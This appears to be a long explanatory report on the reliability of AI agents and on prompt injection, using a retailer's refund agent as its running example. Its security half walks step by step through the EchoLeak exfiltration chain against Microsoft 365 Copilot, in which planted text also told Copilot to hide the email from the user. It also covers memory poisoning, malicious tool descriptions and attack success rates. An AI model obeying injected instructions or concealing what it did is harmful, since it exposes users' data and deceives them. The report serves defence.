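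When two runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps in 60% of cases. Even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so this is not very surprising. Yagubyan suggests that companies monitor the first two calls. That would catch many differences but perhaps few failures, because in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* agreement between runs at the second step predicted a wrong final answer little or no better than chance.

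The wording of the task affected how consistently agents filled in the details more than the choice of model did. The overlap in those details was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones. The retailer can address this without changing its hardware by writing clearer instructions. For example, "Refund damaged goods" leaves open whether a dented box counts as damage, and one more sentence would settle it.

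### When variation matters

Yagubyan also found that agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences were very similar from run to run, and 61.2% of the time when they were less similar. Variation in the details of the tool calls had no clear link with failure, because a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". That finding probably doesn't carry over to payments, where a different detail could mean paying £450 instead of £45.

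A deterministic agent can be wrong every time. If the words "came in two bits" lead the refund agent to refuse, repeatable serving means it will refuse whenever it receives the same text. This makes the fault easier to reproduce and would help anyone replaying a past run. But customers rarely send identical messages, and repeatable serving doesn't guarantee that the agent will treat "arrived in two pieces" the same way as "came in two bits". Earlier research that Yagubyan cites found that superficial changes to a prompt's format could change results greatly.

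An agent that varies can still be acceptable. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so both versions of that sentence were right. The retailer can accept 5,000 differently worded emails if each one states the correct amount, and it doesn't matter whether the agent found an order by number or by email address. But the retailer does need the same answer every time on whether an order is within 30 days, and ordinary code can check that. Researchers at Princeton measure an agent's consistency separately from its average success, and a company should do the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, but for a refund agent the main objections are its cost and how little it would fix.

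Clerks vary too, so managers can reasonably reject a demand that an agent never vary. If clerks get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, customers are better off overall with the agent, provided its mistakes are no more serious. But these experiments compared models only with one another, so we don't know from them whether agents vary less than clerks. The retailer could test this by taking 200 old requests, changing the names, and giving them twice, a month apart, to both the clerks and the agent. It would then count how many decisions changed and how many were wrong.

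Even if the rates were equal, a clerk who turned down a claim in the morning would probably recognise it in the afternoon, whereas the agent would treat it as new. If the agent pays a certain false claim one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, a customer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of being paid at least once. The retailer can reduce that risk by having its software write every refusal into the order record, where the agent will see it the next time it looks up the order.

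## How reliable are agents over many runs and long tasks?

A retailer's agent that handles 90% of refund requests correctly might fail on any request one time in ten, or it might always fail on the same tenth of requests. The average is the same, but the second kind of failure is much easier to manage. If the agent always fails on orders with two delivery addresses, the retailer can send those orders to staff. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. Agents have become far more accurate since 2024, but only a little more consistent.

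### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of completing a task, and each run is independent of the others. Researchers use two measures for $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Researchers average each measure over a set of tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep one that works. A retailer's agent pays the customer after a single run, so the retailer should care more about pass^k.

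An erratic agent and a predictable agent can both have an average success rate of 90%. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, while the predictable agent always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the other.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

If eight customers send the erratic agent the same complaint, there is a 57% chance that it gets at least one of them wrong.

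Real agents are somewhere in between. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow a company's policies while using its tools. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, that figure would have been 2%. Many of its failures, though far from all, must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks.

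### How errors add up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one run. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the four LLM calls in the kettle refund will all be right 96% of the time. About 200 of 5,000 daily requests would therefore go wrong. A 100-step task would succeed only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To raise that to 90%, the agent could make at most about one error in every 950 steps.

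This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, attributes much of models' progress in completing longer tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

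Repair works well in programming, where a failed test or error message often reveals the mistake. Refunds give much less feedback. If the agent refunds £45 for an undamaged kettle, the payment system returns "refund confirmed", just as it would for a cracked one.

Errors also tend to cluster within a run. When the agent picks the toaster order instead of the kettle order, every later step is wrong, but only one run fails. The same number of wrong steps would spoil more runs if the errors were independent. The error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how many customers an agent will treat wrongly, and it is better to count failed requests directly.

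### Twelve measures of reliability

In the most detailed study of agents' reliability so far, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team, from Princeton University, took its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that certify equipment for safety. It divided reliability into four dimensions:

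- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults and rewording
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence is a good guide to success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

The Princeton team used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the marking scheme. The team therefore kept only the 26 verified tasks. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

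Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which removes deliberate randomness but not the effects of server load. In other runs, they reworded the requests (sometimes with typos and abbreviations), simulated tool failures, and renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used another LLM, GPT-4o, to check the record of each run for broken rules.

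To measure outcome consistency, they give each task a score of

$$(2s-1)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of the agent's runs on that task that succeeded, and then average the scores over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed and half fail. One of the paper's examples is an airline agent that grants the same refund in three runs out of five. The share is 0.6, so the score is 0.04.

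The predictable agent from the earlier example scores 1, because each of its tasks always succeeds or always fails. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A real test with only five runs would make it look somewhat steadier than it is, with an average score of about 0.71, because 59% of its tasks would succeed all five times by luck.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both sets of tasks. The tracker uses a corrected formula. An earlier version of the study used a faulty one that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The range of 30% to 75% in the researchers' first announcement, *New Paper*, dates from before the correction.

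The next table gives all twelve measures for three models on the 26 airline tasks. The best score on every measure is 1. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Average success rates were 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-5.5.

| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
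|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Types of action | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Order of actions | Runs take actions in the same order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | Runs have similar costs and durations | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Tool failures don't reduce success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
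| | Environment | Changed data formats don't reduce success | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Prompts | Rewording doesn't reduce success | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result of each task | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
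| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Harm severity | Broken rules do little harm | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

### What improved and what barely did

The table shows a large improvement in calibration and compliance and a small one in outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 is a large one from another company, so the differences are not due to time alone. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so an agent can become less consistent as it improves from hopeless to mediocre. But these two models' success rates, 20.5% and 79.5%, are equally far from 50%, so the consistency formula gives neither an advantage. The rise from 0.76 to 0.83 is therefore probably a fair measure of how slowly consistency has improved, although it rests on only 26 tasks.

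Google's models show a similar pattern on GAIA. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, while the overall consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. All 15 agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order of those actions. The order matters little if the customer gets the right refund either way, but when it varies, the agent's work is harder to check.

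Robustness looks like the smallest problem, with most agents scoring close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was easier than it sounds. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's appendix, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as lasting failures. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. Most recent models coped with it on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

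Many older models were badly overconfident. Recent ones estimate their overall success rate much better, but they don't necessarily know which tasks they got wrong. An agent that gives every refund a confidence of 80% and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer learns nothing about which refunds to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 80%, but a discrimination score of just 0.54. On the airline tasks, setting aside the least confident cases would barely have improved most models' accuracy on the rest, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A retailer should therefore be wary of letting the agent decide which refunds a person needs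 to see.

Recent models broke far fewer rules, but GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about 6% of the airline tasks. The most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 implies an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages on other measures cannot hide rare but serious harm.

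The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one type of agent software for each, and another design might be more or less consistent. An LLM judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study also does not cover attackers. The researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a stray file and through copies of the test on the web, and they closed these routes before the final version.

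### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs measuring separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the erratic and predictable agents above. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would automatically be consistent, but current agents are far from perfect. They add that perfect scores are likely to remain out of reach because developers keep introducing harder tests as models improve.

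That last point is weaker for a retailer, whose refund requests don't get harder each year. If agents reach 99% accuracy on these requests, the outcome consistency score cannot be lower than 0.96, so it is almost the same for both kinds of agent. The difference still matters to the retailer, because 1% of 5,000 requests is 50 customers a day. If those 50 all have orders with two delivery addresses, the retailer can fix the problem in an afternoon, but if they could be anyone, it has to check every request or accept the losses.

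Newer tests don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 31% in all three. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on a group of tasks labelled "stop", where it solved each task either every time or not at all. On one of the three groups, however, 11 of the 13 agents did not get a single task right all three times. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, runs a live test on airline service tasks called *τ²-Bench*. The top score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, by GPT-5.1. That is a fairly old model, and OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the providers that serve models, so the score is weak evidence of the best that current agents can do.

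### Longer tasks, at 50% and at 80%

METR's results show very rapid progress, which seems at first to contradict Princeton's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it should complete with a given probability. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent runs. METR runs each agent six times on each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and uses it to find the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

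In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It could not give a more precise figure because its current tasks don't allow reliable measurements above 16 hours. The 80% horizon was only a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five.

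A company would want a success rate far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in it, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. The shape of METR's curve still allows a rough estimate. If the horizon shrinks from 16 hours at a 50% success rate to 3 hours at 80%, it shrinks to about four minutes at 99%. This extrapolates well beyond what METR measured, and refunds are not software tasks. But it shows how a model can succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days and still not be dependable on tasks that take a few minutes.

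METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the ones it measures, but they don't always move together in the short run. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a LessWrong forum discussion about Claude Opus 4.5, a commenter noted that the 80% horizon had stayed at about half an hour over several model releases while the 50% horizon jumped, though with wide margins of error. The 80% horizon has since grown about sixfold, if the report about Mythos Preview is right. That comparison is approximate because METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models.

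METR also reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would succeed six times in a row on fewer than 2% of them. So GPT-5 was fairly consistent on most of these tasks, even near the limit of its abilities. A company can make use of that consistency only if it can tell in advance which third a task belongs to.

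METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and a program can check the result. A complaint about a wedding present with no order number might take a clerk only three minutes, but it doesn't come with clear instructions, and a program can't check whether it was handled correctly.

### Fixed code around the model

The usual way to make an agent more reliable is to take decisions away from the LLM. Programmers write ordinary code for the steps that must not vary and leave the LLM only those that require understanding language. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, calls this "hybrid reasoning", and one of its executives says agents need a "deterministic backbone" of rules and fixed sequences. He describes an online shop whose agent can be inventive when it recommends products but must follow strict rules when it answers questions about an order's status.

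The retailer could divide the kettle refund like this:

1. The LLM reads the customer's message and fills in a short form with the order number and a reason, chosen from "damaged", "never arrived", "changed my mind" and "other".
2. Code looks up the order and checks that it belongs to this customer, that delivery was no more than 30 days ago and that nobody has already refunded it.
3. If the reason is "damaged" and the price is £100 or less, code pays the price on the order to the original card. Otherwise it passes the case to a member of staff.
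4. The LLM writes the email, and code inserts the amount.

A few lines of code now prevent the LLM from paying £450 instead of £45, paying twice or sending the confirmation before the payment. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in Princeton's tests. Errors also compound less. When four LLM calls all mattered and each had a 99% chance of success, there were about 200 bad outcomes a day. Now only one call can affect the money, so there are about 50. The code can be wrong too, for example if a programmer counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. It will then be wrong for every customer until an engineer corrects it.

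In this design, the code guarantees the amount, the date and the card, but it can't check the item's condition. The payment still depends on the LLM to judge whether a dented box counts as "damaged", and its answer may vary from one run to the next.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents behave more consistently when they have fewer choices. GPT-5.5 had a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench's airline tasks, which offer a limited set of tools and rules, and 0.61 on GAIA, where it could search anywhere on the web, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's structure may explain part of this gap, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed workflows.

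Fixing the steps in advance makes an agent less flexible. An agent that can choose its own steps might respond to a failed order lookup by searching for the customer's email address, or notice that a parcel reached her on day 31 only because the courier had lost it for a week. The fixed version does neither unless a programmer planned for it. Rabanser and colleagues also say that an agent that can try different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Salesforce warns that overly constrained agents end up apologising that they cannot answer, but it gives no figures for how often this happens or for how many errors the fixed rules prevent.

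A retailer can measure this cost by running both designs on the same past requests, with the payment tool switched off, and counting the wrong payments each would have made and the cases each passes to staff. If the fixed version passes one request in ten to staff, that is 500 a day. At three minutes each, they would take 25 hours, or about three full-time clerks. The retailer can then compare those wages with the cost of the refunds that the freer agent gets wrong.

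## How can an outsider take over a company's agent, and can it be prevented?

An outsider can redirect an agent by getting the right text into its input, and nobody has found a way to make an LLM ignore such text every time. Since 2025, developers have made these attacks much less likely to succeed, at least against the best models. A company can do more by assuming that some attacks will work and limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The fixed code that makes a refund agent more reliable also helps here, because it blocks a £900 payment whatever the attacker's message says.

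### Instructions and data in one text

The refund agent's LLM receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as parts of one text. Training makes the LLM follow the retailer's instructions most of the time, but nothing in how it computes the next token prevents it from following instructions in the customer's message.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older security problem, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'"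 in an LLM, which has no separate channel for data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. At the retailer, a customer could send a message containing a paragraph made to look like a new refund policy. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions are in content from a third party, such as a web page, a product review or a courier's delivery note. The attacker never has to contact the agent, and the victim may be somebody else.

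A company whose agent serves only its own staff has to worry mainly about indirect attacks. The refund agent's users are strangers, so it faces both direct and indirect attacks. It also faces customers who falsely claim that a kettle is damaged, but this is ordinary fraud, which can fool human clerks too.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a security company, found that they could steal data through it by sending the employee a single email. She didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the path of the data:

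1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for a human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into the LLM's input along with internal documents.
3. The LLM's output follows the planted instructions. It includes a link to an image, and the link's web address contains confidential data from the documents. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses links written in a less common format.
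4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. Requesting an image means sending its full address to a server, and this address contains the data.
5. The program is set to refuse images from unapproved sites. However, a Microsoft Teams service is on the approved list and will fetch other addresses on request. The link goes through Teams, and the attacker reads the data in the log of his own server.

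The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak proves that such an attack can work on a widely used product, but it isn't evidence of how often criminals try one. They do seem interested, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that they were developing tools for indirect injection against agents.

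Microsoft had several safeguards, and each failed for a different, narrow reason. The leak was possible because Copilot had access to private data, took in text from outsiders and had a way to send data out. If any one of these had been missing, the attack would have failed. A way to send data out can be hard to spot. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, but it could leak data by displaying a picture, which few people would think of as sending anything.

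The refund agent has the same combination because it can read the customer database and customers' messages and send emails. The retailer can't do without the messages, but it can let the agent see only one customer's orders at a time and send emails only to the address on the order. An attacker who wants money needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has a payment tool.

### Poisoned memory, poisoned tools and stolen credentials

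An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's long-term memory can affect other people's conversations with it weeks later, as a threat analyst explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. For example, a note that customers of a certain courier never need to send photographs could cost the retailer money until somebody found it. Another expert in the article considers customer service agents especially vulnerable, though so far mostly security researchers have demonstrated the technique. The retailer can reduce the risk by having ordinary code write the agent's records in fixed fields, such as "refused" and a date, instead of letting the LLM save free text from customers' messages.

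An outsider can also take over an agent through its tools. The LLM receives each tool's description as part of its input, so whoever writes the description can put instructions in it. If the retailer adds a parcel-tracking tool from another company, it is trusting that company's software, the tool's description, and every later update to that description.

An attacker who has the agent's credentials doesn't need to mislead the LLM. In August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the company Salesloft, to copy data that Drift's business customers kept at Salesforce. These tokens let one program use another without a password and are unrelated to the tokens an LLM generates. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts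 of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to access a very small number of accounts. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, but narrower permissions might have helped. One of the thieves' queries asked for up to 10,000 customer cases, and a chat agent talking to one visitor at a time should rarely need so many.

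### What competitions and system cards measured

The best evidence about prompt injection comes from public competitions in which people try to hijack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The success rates given in the paper are higher, presumably because they leave out some of the attempts. They are 5.7% for direct attacks, which are typed to the agent, and 27.1% for indirect ones, which are hidden in material the agent reads. For attacks meant to trigger a prohibited action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. A retailer that tests only what customers type could therefore miss the more dangerous route, such as text hidden in a courier's delivery note.

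*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in indirect attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran it with several AI developers and with government institutes from the UK and the US. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three types of agent, those that worked through business tools, as the refund agent does, were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8%.

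Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound. That bound applies only to single-turn attacks. An attacker who can send the refund agent several messages, adjusting each to the last reply, might do better.

Developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, their reports on tests of a new model. The figures below come from OpenAI's card for Astra and from reports on other tests: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Each figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

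| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
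| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | – | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, as reported by OpenAI | – | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, as reported by OpenAI | – | 8.5% in 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 2.3% in 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 94.3% in 15 |

Opus 5 and Astra both did much better than the models before them. GPT-5.6 Sol has different rates in the two companies' results, so the companies probably used different attacks or settings. The results therefore don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

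Models on the public tracker differ widely. Open models generally did worse than closed ones, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A retailer that runs an open-weight model itself to get repeatable output may therefore end up with an agent that is much easier to hijack.

An agent's resistance to attack depends on its setting as well as its model. Opus 4.6 often failed with a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. None of these settings is a refund desk, so the retailer can't assume that a rate from a system card applies to its own agent.

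Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But in other agent tests, run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in live use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A customer-facing agent needs to resist text planted by third parties and to refuse malicious users, which are separate skills.

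### Why a low rate is still high for a persistent attacker

A rate of 1% sounds low, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an attack rate of that size as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The pass@k formula applies again, but here the attacker is the one who needs only one success. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, he would need about 350 independent attempts to have an even chance of succeeding. A program could easily make that many attempts, though a person would find it tedious, and the refund agent already receives 5,000 messages a day.

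Repeated attacks on an agent aren't independent of one another. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100, but would have reached 99% if the attempts were independent. Some tasks seem to resist almost every attack, while others can be broken quickly. In the 2026 competition, attackers broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but a real attacker can look for a company whose agent does one of the weaker tasks. Successes in that competition also kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

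Attackers can practise away from their victim. Anyone can rent the model behind the refund agent, write plausible refund instructions and try thousands of messages in private. The retailer would see only the few that worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, and one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios with small changes.

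Less careful attackers will leave traces. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because someone refining an attack is likely to cause some. At the retailer, a customer account whose messages lead to three rejected payment calls in an hour deserves a look from staff.

### Training and filters

Developers make models more resistant by attacking them during training and rewarding them for staying on the user's task. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker. In its own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, so the failure rate fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. These tests used the same family of automated attackers as the training, so they may overstate Astra's resistance. The 8.5% from Gray Swan's attacks has the advantage that outsiders wrote the attacks, but it allows up to 15 attempts, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures.

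Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who ran two attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks with new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 tasks and the other in 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of the four versions of the experiment. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly a few tricks worded in thousands of ways.

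They then built a system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks worked on the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time, and the agents still did their ordinary tasks as well as before. Attackers who adapted to the defence did better, as they generally do against training and filters. They succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks after about 250 tries.

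A filter is a separate program that inspects incoming text and removes anything that looks like an attack. In the same research, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one type than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter removed whole documents, including the information the agent needed. A customer with a cracked kettle might get no refund for the same reason if they forwarded an odd-looking delivery email.

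These measures are still worth having. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's added safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent from 7.03% to 2.09%, so an attacker needs on average more than three times as many attempts. But a successful attack does as much damage as before, and one may be enough if the agent can refund any amount to any card.

### CaMeL: a plan that the attacker cannot rewrite

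In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that assumes an LLM may be misled and limits the consequences. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, explains how CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs, a planner and a reader. The planner decides what to do and never receives untrusted text. The reader extracts facts from that text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it.

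CaMeL assumes that the agent's user is trustworthy, as an employee usually is. The refund agent's users are not, so the retailer would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted request and the customer's message as untrusted data. The kettle refund would then go like this:

1. The planner receives the refund policy and an instruction to process one request. Its output is a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language: get the order number and reason from the message, look up the order, check the policy, pay, send an email.
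2. The interpreter starts the program. It passes the customer's message to the reader and asks for an order number and a reason.
3. The reader's output is the order number and "damaged". The interpreter stores both, labelled as coming from the customer. If the message contained hidden instructions, the output might be wrong, but the planner never receives it and the plan stays the same.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and stores the price of £45, the card and the email address. It labels them as coming from the order system and as readable only by this customer and the retailer's staff.
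5. Before the payment goes through, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and its labels and either allows or denies it. The retailer's policy allows a payment only if the amount and the card both come from the order system. A card number taken from the message would fail.
6. Another policy checks that the recipient of the email may read everything in it. If another customer's address had somehow got into the text, the interpreter would not send it.

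The labels matter because protecting the plan isn't enough. *CaMeLoT* points out that an attacker may leave the choice of tool alone and change the data that goes into it, such as the card number in a legitimate refund. Labels might also have stopped EchoLeak, since the outside server was not permitted to read the confidential data, but only if Microsoft had checked the display of images as well as the tools.

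CaMeL does not protect the reader's judgement. A message that gets the reader to output "damaged" for an undamaged kettle still earns its sender £45. The retailer also needs to check that the order belongs to the person writing, or an attacker could supply someone else's order number.

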